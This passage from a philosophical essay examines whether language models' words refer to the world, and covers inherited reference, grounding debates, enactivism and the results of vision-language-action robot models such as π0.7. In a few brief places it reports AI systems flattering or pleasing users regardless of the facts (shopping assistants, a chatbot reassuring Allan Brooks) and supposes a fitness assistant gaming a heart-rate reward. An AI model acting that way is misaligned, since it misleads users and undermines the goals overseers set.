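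Coelho Mollo and Millière base their answer on theories of how brain states represent things. On these theories, a state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution or learning must also have selected the state because it carries that information. This selection gives the state a function, so it can misrepresent things, which smoke cannot do because it has no function. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so one of these cells misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge.

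A language model can carry information about coconuts because people who had handled coconuts wrote about them. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium is equally indirect. It is harder for the model's states to acquire the function of carrying this information, because training on text alone seems to select states only for predicting text. To supply that function, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which raters compare answers by standards that include truthfulness. This training preserves states that help the model give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. In a Brains Blog post about the paper, they argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in formal domains such as board games. If so, the Othello network could represent the board because doing so helped it predict legal moves.

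The argument from ratings is weaker than it looks, because a rater who believes a common misconception will prefer answers that repeat it. The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues studied learned to please customers whether or not the product had the feature they wanted. In such cases, training seems to select states because they produce answers people approve of, and truth matters only as far as people can recognise it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that animals raise the same problem, since a frog's evolutionary history does not settle whether the cells that trigger its tongue represent flies or small dark moving things. Training on answers that a program can check avoids the problem with raters, but it covers subjects such as proofs and code rather than ordinary objects such as coconuts.

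Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may divide up the world quite differently from human concepts. If so, a model's words and states could both be about the world but about different things in it. The word "coconut" could refer to coconuts because of its history in English, while the state that produced it tracked something broader, such as ingredients in tropical recipes.

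### Whether grounding belongs to organisms with needs

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this theory works for frogs only because frogs are already connected to their surroundings. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026.) A cat stalking a mouse tracks the mouse's position and speed, and cares about catching it. Cojocariu calls this connection basic grounding, and holds that it exists before any word or representation. A child who has chased cats and felt their claws already has such a connection, and she attaches the word "cat" to it when she learns the word. A model learns how the word relates to other words, and Cojocariu thinks it cannot recover the missing experience from those relations.

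He also argues that selection works differently in frogs and models. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so its states are tested against its own needs. Training tests a model's states against text and ratings, and only the raters have any contact with the world that lies behind those ratings. Cojocariu accepts that a causal chain leads from real fires through writers to the model's weights, but he distinguishes this causal ancestry from causal coupling. The cells that detect a fly in the frog stop firing when the fly leaves, whereas the model's weights would stay the same even if every fire on Earth went out.

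This is a real difference, but reference doesn't seem to require coupling. Peano died in 1932, so Luke is no more coupled to him than a model is. Cojocariu could reply that Luke is coupled to many other things, and that he can use "Peano" only because he first learned words for those things. His objection would then be that a language has to start from direct encounters. An externalist can agree and add that English did start that way, in the lives of its speakers. They disagree about whether each user of a language also has to start from direct encounters.

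Cojocariu's best example is a group of settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model may keep suggesting that a tired settler step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. A defender of inheritance can say that this is terrible advice because "outside" in the model's sentence refers to what is beyond the airlock. Cojocariu could answer that the settlers supply this meaning themselves, as they would if ants had traced the words. But if the settler mentions that she is on Mars, a model can use that information to suggest something else, while ants would not change their tracks. The example shows that a model can easily be out of date about its users' surroundings, which is a serious practical problem but not a failure to refer.

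### Whether borrowed grounding counts

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also emphasise that models depend on human text, but they conclude that a model avoids the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already connected the text to the world. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé compare two ways a person can get from a question to a claim. She can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or she can put the question to a model and interpret its answer. She also has direct experience of the world, and the model has no equivalent.

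On their account, a model's answer is sound for a person in situation *h* if

*A*(*h*) ⊆ *B*(*h*)

where *A*(*h*) is the set of claims that a reader takes from the answer and *B*(*h*) is the set that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts. The symbol means that *A* contains nothing outside *B*. Any claim outside *B* is a hallucination. Suppose every reliable source gives the same wrong height for a mountain. A model that repeats this figure is wrong but not hallucinating. If it invents another figure that happens to be correct, it is hallucinating. The standard is what people's texts support, and the actual height of the mountain does not enter into it.

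People in different situations may also type the same words, and an answer is safe for all of them only if each of its claims is safe for every one of them. If a British user and an American user both ask whether a football is round, either "yes" or "no" would mislead one of them. It would be safe to tell both that a soccer ball is round and an American football is not.

Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with Floridi and colleagues less than it sounds, because they also accept that models depend completely on human mediation and call this a substantial difference from animals. The two sides dispute whether the grounding ever becomes the model's own. Floridi and colleagues hold that a person has to interpret the output before it makes any claim about the world, while Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state with the right history has its content whether or not anyone reads the output.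 The latter view seems more natural when a model controls other software. If the model reads a report of a leak and closes the right valve, nobody has to interpret its output for the leak to stop. Floridi and colleagues could answer that engineers had already decided which valve each command would close.

In 2023, Christoph Durt, Tom Froese and Thomas Fuchs offered a related account that puts more emphasis on how people use language. They argued that much of meaning lies in common patterns of use, and that a model can learn the statistical outline of these patterns without the experience of the people who created them. But writing is only one part of language use. People also keep rearranging the patterns they inherit, which Durt and his colleagues compare to making a collage. They think the success of language models shows how much our own speech follows patterns, including clichés.

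### Whether human language describes the world

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, an essay from May 2026, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz goes much further and argues that human words are not grounded in the world either. He imagines archaeologists finding tablets in an unknown script and an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. We would still ask what the symbols meant. Barenholtz thinks a language model is such an algorithm for our own language. To the model, "red" is only a position relative to words such as "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", and this is enough for it to learn to talk. He concludes that language works similarly in people. Its role, he says, is to generate more language, mental images and eventually coordinated action, and its meaning does not come from establishing facts.

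In a reader's comment on the essay, John Bishop says Barenholtz uses the phrase "there is a chair in the living room" to show that the right continuation depends on context. The phrase is also a good test of the theory, because anyone can check it by looking. Suppose a woman says it to a guest who needs a seat, not knowing that her husband sold the chair that morning. The guest looks, finds no chair and tells her so. From the conversation alone, "Thanks, I'll get it" was a much more likely reply. Only the chair's absence explains why he said something else, and why she then takes back a sentence that was a good continuation when she said it.

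Bishop reports that Barenholtz also includes "perceptual confirmation" among the things a statement can generate. His theory can then handle the case, because the woman's statement led the guest to expect a chair and he did not see one. But whether he sees one depends on what is in the room. So on his theory, a statement can be wrong because of what is in the world, which is most of what people mean when they say a statement describes reality. If Barenholtz leaves confirmation out, it is hard to see why the woman should take her statement back.

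Barenholtz's inference from models to people has another weakness, which is that the patterns in text depend partly on the world, even if a model can learn to talk from those patterns alone. "Red" often occurs near "firetruck" because many fire engines are red and people have seen them. If towns had always painted them green, the text would be different. His view is more convincing for greetings and small talk, which people don't check against the facts.

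### What a word's history cannot supply

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that a history of use can explain how a model's words connect to earlier human uses, but argues that this explanation is incomplete. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model gains from reference if reference is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference allows the model's sentences to be false about the world. If the model's "Peano" refers to Peano, the sentence it learned from Luke's article is false about him, even though training rewarded the model for matching the article.

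Inheriting reference is a modest gain, because reference is easy to pass on. In the witness model, a copied report adds no evidence, but its words refer to the same things as the words in the original. A language model could inherit the reference of every word it uses and still be wrong much of the time.

Inheriting reference from other speakers also does not supply acquaintance or skill. A man who cannot tell elms from beeches still refers to both, but he may not know what a beech wood looks like in October, and he cannot find a beech for a carpenter who needs one. A book could help by telling him that beeches have smooth grey bark, because he can already see and feel bark. People born blind can learn a great deal from such descriptions, but they have other senses. A model that has only text can repeat the description without being able to pick out the tree.

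Answerability is more complicated, because relying on experts already involves some of it. The man uses "beech" for whatever tree the experts call a beech, so he should accept their corrections. Models accept corrections too, at least within a conversation. But proper deference means accepting corrections from a botanist, not from anyone who disagrees. Researchers could test this by having a botanist and a confident amateur each correct a model's use of "beech", sometimes with reasons and sometimes without. A model that agreed with whoever spoke last would be deferring to its user rather than to experts, much as the chatbot that reassured Allan Brooks did.

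Even a model that always deferred to the right experts would depend on them to check claims against the world. The division of linguistic labour helps people learn the truth about beeches only because some of them can examine a tree's leaves and discover that the books are wrong. If everyone relied on someone else, the word "beech" might still refer to beeches because of how it was used in the past, but nobody would notice a mistake in the books.

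## Giving models senses, bodies and consequences

A model with a camera can take in a picture of a beech, so it does not have to rely on books about beeches. Many current models learn from images as well as text. Some control robots, and others run computer programs and receive the results. The objection that models have only text does not apply to these models, so critics must rely more on their other objections.

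### How images enter a language model

A language model usually takes in a photograph in four steps:

1. A program cuts the photograph into small squares. An image 448 pixels wide and high, cut into squares of 14 pixels, gives 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 squares.
2. The program turns the colours in each square into a vector, and a separate network, the vision encoder, mixes information between these vectors. The vector for a square of grey bark can then reflect the leaves above it.
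3. Another layer converts the results into vectors of the same length as those for words, often merging neighbouring squares.
4. The language model receives these vectors in one sequence with the words of the user's question, and its attention layers draw on both to predict the answer.

Searle's remark that a camera would supply "just more Chinese" fits image input to language models quite well, since a photograph reaches the model as more vectors. But photographs, unlike descriptions, give the model evidence that does not depend on what people believe. If every book said that beeches have rough bark, photographs would still show smooth bark. The correction during training often does depend on people's beliefs, because developers commonly compare the model's answer with what somebody wrote about the photograph. If the caption calls a beech an elm, "elm" counts as right. Even so, images probably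 helped GPT-4 to rate words more as people do.

### From camera to movement

A vision-language-action model takes in images and an instruction and produces movements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its output as a special language of commands for steering a robot. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters, built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It works as follows:

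1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with earlier frames taken a second apart. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints.
2. The prompt names the task ("peel vegetables") and the current step ("pick up the peeler"). It can include a picture, generated by a separate model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.
3. A language model that already accepts images, called the backbone, processes all of this together.
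4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's activations to produce commands for the next 50 time steps.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the process repeats with new images. Most of the robots execute 50 commands a second, so the plan changes about two or three times a second.

The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement. During training, a program mixes each recorded movement *a* with random noise *n*:

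*x* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *n*

Here *s* lies between 0 and 1. The network is given *x* and learns to predict *a* − *n*, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network makes this prediction five times and applies a fifth of the predicted change each time. If a joint should turn 10 degrees and the random starting value is −5, the whole change is 15 degrees, and each step adds 3 degrees.

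Often more than one movement would work, and this method allows for that. For example, some people reach round a mug on the left and others on the right. A network trained to output the average of these movements would knock the mug over, but one that starts from random numbers can end up with either movement.

The training objective has the same form as next-token prediction, in that it raises the probability of the recorded movement, given the images and the prompt. Most of the recordings are of people operating robots by remote control, so the model learns largely from other people's actions, as a text model learns from other people's sentences. Ai and colleagues also include episodes in which earlier versions of the model controlled the robot and sometimes failed. The model learns from a failure, such as a dropped cup, only indirectly. A person labels the episode as containing a mistake,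 and the prompt later asks for a performance without mistakes.

### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

If such a model had only memorised movements, it would fail when the objects or the room changed. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. They report a high overall success rate, well above those of their two previous models. They also told it to do the opposite of what the training data showed, such as putting the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish. π0.7 did this much better than the older models, which suggests that the instructions, and not just the look of the scene, were controlling its movements.

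*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct on clearing tables and on longer tasks. *VLaRL* (2026) added reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements, to an existing model. *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) added training on the geometry of scenes. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, on whole tasks it had not been trained to do.

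| Test | Success (%) | Without the addition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VLAct, clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 86.6 | 73.3 |
| VLAct, longer tasks under changed conditions | 82.5 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, stacking cups in new colours | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, pushing blocks in new shapes | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| Geometry training, one familiar and five new objects | 60.0 | 46.7 |
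| π0.5, unfamiliar tasks | 24.0 | – |

These tests differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't rank the models. Many of the numbers also come from few attempts. The difference for cups, 25 successes out of 40 against 22 out of 40, could easily be chance. The drop in success from new objects to new tasks is harder to dismiss. π0.5 succeeded more than 80% of the time on several familiar tasks, though it never managed some others, such as placing cups. Among the unfamiliar tasks, it sometimes closed a microwave but failed to close a laptop, which almost any chatbot can explain how to do.

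Training on more data improves robot models, but the amounts involved are large. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of recorded robot movement, equal to more than eleven years of continuous recording. The model succeeded on 57.4% of attempts in RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated household tasks, nearly 11 percentage points above the previous best.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although none of its folding data came from those arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization*. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that this matched expert operators who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience but had never folded with these arms before. The arms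 are longer and positioned differently from those in the folding data, so copying the recorded movements would not have worked. The skill was evidently not tied to the body that supplied the data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each body has to learn its skills through its own experience.

The same company asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, one researcher recalls that an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after about half an hour of rewording the instructions. Physical Intelligence searched the training data for air fryers and found two episodes of its own, plus some in a public dataset, all quite different from the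 test. The company chose these demonstrations itself, and outsiders have not repeated them.

### Whether acting helps a network learn language

In these robots, language helps action. The model in *Qwen-VLA* (2026), for example, moved a robot's hand towards sunglasses, a plush doll and a toy duck, though none of them appeared in its robot data. It had presumably learned to recognise them from captioned images. Defenders of embodiment need evidence of the reverse, that acting improves understanding of language.

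People often cite a 2025 robot-arm study from Jun Tani's laboratory in Okinawa as such evidence. The preprint, *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024), describes it in detail. The arm handled blocks of five colours. It could grasp a block, move it in four directions, or put it on a green, blue or yellow one, which gave eight actions and 40 combinations of action and colour, such as "move red left". For each combination, the researchers recorded ten sequences of video and joint angles, with the blocks in different places.

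Their network has one part for vision, one for joint angles and one for words. Training pushed the part for words and the part that combines vision and movement towards the same short vector for each sequence, so the sentence and the movement had to share a structure. The researchers varied the number of colours and actions and the share of combinations used for training, then tested the network on the rest. The table shows how often the network produced the right sentence for a recorded movement whose combination was not used in training. The shares for the smallest set differ slightly from the column headings because its nine combinations do not divide evenly.

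| Colours and actions | Trained on 80% | Trained on 60% | Trained on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 (40 combinations) | 71.0 | 67.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 and 6 (30) | 61.7 | 60.2 | 47.9 |
| 5 and 3 (15) | 62.0 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| 3 and 3 (9) | 59.0 | 56.0 | 41.0 |

With 40 combinations and the most training, the network did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones with the blocks in new places (72.5%). With nine combinations, the gap was about 12 points. Variety evidently helped the network separate "red" from "move left" and recombine them. OIST's announcement, *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, compares this to a toddler who learns "red" faster from many red things than from one red truck.

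The study does not show that action improves language learning, because every version of the network had the movement data. The network also did not act. A programmed controller moved the arm to make the recordings, and in the tests the network only predicted what the camera and joints would register. It was like the carried kitten in Held and Hein's experiment, if that kitten had also been given a record of how the other kitten's legs had moved.

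The network's internal vectors are better evidence of an influence. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues found that the actions were arranged in much the same way for every colour, with similar movements close together and grasping between moving and stacking. Movement probably contributed to this arrangement, but the sentences could have contributed too, since all the stacking commands contain "put" and all the moving commands contain "move".

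In a follow-up study, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), a simulated robot acted for itself. It had wheels, an arm, a simple camera and touch sensors. It received commands built from six verbs, six colours and five objects, such as "push red pillar left", and practised 60 of the 180 combinations. Whenever it achieved any of the possible goals, even one it hadn't been commanded to achieve, a second voice named what it had done, in a simplified version of what a parent does.

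The robot earned a reward for obeying the command and another for curiosity, which measured how far an observation changed its expectations:

curiosity = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

In a simplified case, *p* is the probability of each outcome before the observation and *q* is the probability after it. Suppose the robot pushes a pole and assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the pole falling and sliding. If the observation raises the probability of a fall to 0.95, the reward is about 0.49. If the robot had already assigned a fall a probability of 0.9, the reward would be only 0.02. The robot therefore earns the most reward by trying things whose results it cannot yet predict. Halfway through training, it kept knocking objects over even though no command required it, according to OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*.

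After 60,000 rounds of training, the curious robots succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. The robots without curiosity reached 80.8% after twice as much training, so curiosity made learning faster but was not necessary for it. The variety of commands mattered more, since even curious robots succeeded on fewer than 30% of new commands when the whole language had only 48 combinations.

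Tinker and colleagues also swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine of ten robots first got these exceptions right, then got worse, and then improved again, much as children say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. We can infer little from this about the role of bodies, because simple networks trained only on verb forms showed a similar pattern decades ago. Tani himself cautions that the robots "are not thinking like children".

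Neither study could have included a version without movement, because their tests required matching sentences with movements. A direct comparison needs a language test that also works for a text-only network. In 2024, Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas made such a comparison for images. They trained networks on different amounts of text, with and without captioned pictures, and tested what the networks had learned about words. Pictures rarely helped unless there was little text, and even then they sometimes didn't help if the network could make full use of the surrounding words. A child hears much less language than a large model is trained on, so this result is compatible with sight greatly helping a child learn words but barely helping the model.

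For robot data, the evidence of a benefit to language is weaker still. *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that its robot followed six of nine new instructions after training on geometry, compared with four without it, but warns against concluding that the language model's grasp of meaning had improved. The design of π0.7 also offers little support for such a benefit. Its backbone learns from robot movements coded as tokens, but its developers keep the action expert's errors from adjusting it. In 2025, Danny Driess and colleagues at the same company found that letting those errors through slowed training and reduced what the robot gained from the web. Acting could still improve language, since developers train these robots to move things and few test the robots' vocabulary afterwards.

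### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a different case for action in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that a system that learns from human data cannot get far beyond what humans already know. They suggest that a model trained on what people thought five thousand years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on what people thought three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from one view to the next by making predictions, running experiments and seeing the results. In the witness model, all the witnesses may share a mistake, which an experiment can reveal but more testimony will not.

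They want future systems to learn from long streams of their own actions and observations, over months or years, instead of from separate short conversations. They also want the reward to come from the environment. When a person rates a recipe by reading it, her judgment limits what the system can learn. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the system can discover a good recipe that an expert would have rejected on paper. A fitness assistant's reward could similarly be based on a person's heart rate and sleep.

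Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated about a hundred million more by trying steps in a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof has no body, so the example supports the case for learning from consequences but not for embodiment itself.

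Feedback from the environment teaches a system only about what its reward measures. A heart-rate monitor cannot measure whether a user wants to live longer or enjoy her evenings, and an assistant rewarded for a low heart rate might advise her to stay in bed. Silver and Sutton propose that people set the general goal and adjust the reward when the results displease them. That is sensible, but it means the system's goals still depend on human judgment. Programs that check a model's code have the same limit, since they test only what people chose to test.

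*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton's proposal leaves out learning by being told, which is how people learn much of what they know. Someone can learn that a mushroom is poisonous without eating it. The objection is right about people, but Silver and Sutton can accept it if a system also checks some of what it is told. Scientists check some of the results they read about, but they would make little progress if they had to repeat every experiment.

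### Whether a software agent practises anything

Software agents are language models that write commands for a computer and use the output to choose the next one. Suppose an agent has to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. It first tests whether a slow payment server is the cause by adding a delay to a test copy of the shop, but nobody is charged twice. It then simulates a customer who presses the payment button twice, and the double charge appears. It changes the program to ignore the second press, runs the test again and finds a single charge.

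The agent has found out what makes a difference by changing one thing at a time. According to Goddu and colleagues, prediction cannot supply this knowledge. Unlike the person watching coloured lights on a wall, the agent can reach the switch. If nobody had noticed this fault before, the agent could not have read the answer anywhere. It still depended on human text to know what a payment server is and why a second press might matter, but the test could have shown that its idea was wrong.

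*Embodied Cognition and the Tokenverse* (2025), a blog post, argues that such agents are not embodied, because in embodied cognition the body helps to constitute thinking, whereas one can draw a clear line between a language model and the environment it works in. One could draw a similar line between a programmer and the remote server she is repairing. She sees the same text as the agent and sends the same commands. On the enactivist view, her body is part of her thinking in other ways, but it is hard to say what her hands and feet contribute to finding this fault beyond typing.

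If the critic takes practice to mean acting, observing the result and correcting the next action, the agent practises without a body. But its work doesn't form lasting habits, as the organist's practice does, unless developers later train the model on records of its successes.

The agent's contact with the world is also narrow. A test can show whether the shop charges a customer only once, but not whether customers find the new button annoying. An agent that directs laboratory equipment has wider contact, because the temperature at which a sample melts does not depend on what anyone has written about it. Such an agent would need something like Smith's attitude to his leaping coffee cup. If a thermometer in melting ice reads 40 degrees, the agent should suspect the thermometer before it revises its beliefs about chemistry. The reading is suspicious only because it conflicts with what the agent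 already knows about ice, so the agent needs coherence as well as contact with the world.

### The reply that nothing is at stake

Enactivists can accept all these results and deny that they matter. Thompson uses the term "sense-making" for how an organism responds to things as good or bad for itself. A robot that drops a sweet potato has failed at a task, but it doesn't need the potato for food. Its cameras and joints give it a kind of sensorimotor grounding, but on this view they give it nothing to care about.

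A robot that monitors its battery and goes to the charger before it runs out would meet part of Di Paolo's requirement, because it would detect worsening conditions and act in time. But it would not make or repair its own parts, as an organism does, and an enactivist will say that a flat battery is bad only for the robot's owner. If a designer added self-repair, the enactivist would have to accept that things can be bad for the robot itself or explain why it matters what the robot is made of. This question is hypothetical for now, since none of the robots in the tests above maintains itself in this way.

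Some critics think that even giving a robot needs would not be enough for it to understand words. Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, accepts that bodies, images and human feedback may improve what he calls functional grounding, the ability to use words well. He argues that they don't explain why a word would mean anything to the system itself, which in his view plausibly requires conscious experience. No success rate could refute this, because the tests don't measure the kind of meaning he has in mind. If he is right, a robot arm would bring a system no closer to understanding than a chatbot, unless having a body helps to produce experience.

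### The enactivists' dilemma

*Sense-Making Reconsidered*, an enactivist preprint, argues that fluent models leave enactivists with two options. Theories of embodied cognition had long implied that nothing could be this competent with language without the meaningful perspective of a living being. Models now have that competence, so either they make sense of things without a living body, or such competence does not require sense-making.

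The preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered* disputes the claim, made in a 2024 book by Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant. It argues that this claim drew much of its support from the failures of earlier AI, and that models have since largely overcome the problem of common sense in practice. This seems right about conversation but less clearly right about physical tasks in a kitchen, where a robot that can process the word "oven" may be unable to turn one on.

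If enactivists accepted that models make sense of things, they would have to give up the link between meaning and life, because a model does not have to keep itself going. The preprint accepts this and proposes that models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker whose embodiment depends on technology. Enactivists could then work out which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organisms. But the proposal would also need an account of what is good or bad for a model. Training rewards some answers, yet a thermostat also has a setting, and enactivists have always denied that the setting matters to the thermostat. If competence with language is what separates models from thermostats, then competence has replaced life as the test of meaning, and little of the original theory is left.

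The other option is to reserve sense-making for living things and accept that fluent language doesn't require it. According to the preprint, this would undermine the claim of Frank and his co-authors that human cognition is bound up with lived experience. If a system can discuss grief, recipes and contract law without making sense of anything, lived experience may contribute less to our own conversations than enactivists suppose. They could no longer infer what people must have lived through from what they can say.

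That loss is smaller if the model's fluency depends on other people's sense-making. Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes context, the situation in which people use words, from co-text, the surrounding text. A model has only co-text, but the patterns that human sense-making left there can make up for much of the missing context. On this view, fluent language requires someone's sense-making, but not necessarily the speaker's. Enactivists would lose the constitutive claim that every competent speaker makes sense of things, but could keep the developmental claim that people become competent by doing so.

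Durt's view also faces a difficulty, because it implies that models should do worse when they have no human patterns to draw on. The agent that repaired the shop found a fault that no one had described, so on this view it must have succeeded by recombining what people had written about similar faults. That explanation is plausible for double charges, but becomes less so as agents work on problems less like anything in their training text. The air fryer example fits the view better. The robot had cameras and arms, but its success rate rose from 5% to 95% because a person spent half an hour working out what to tell it.
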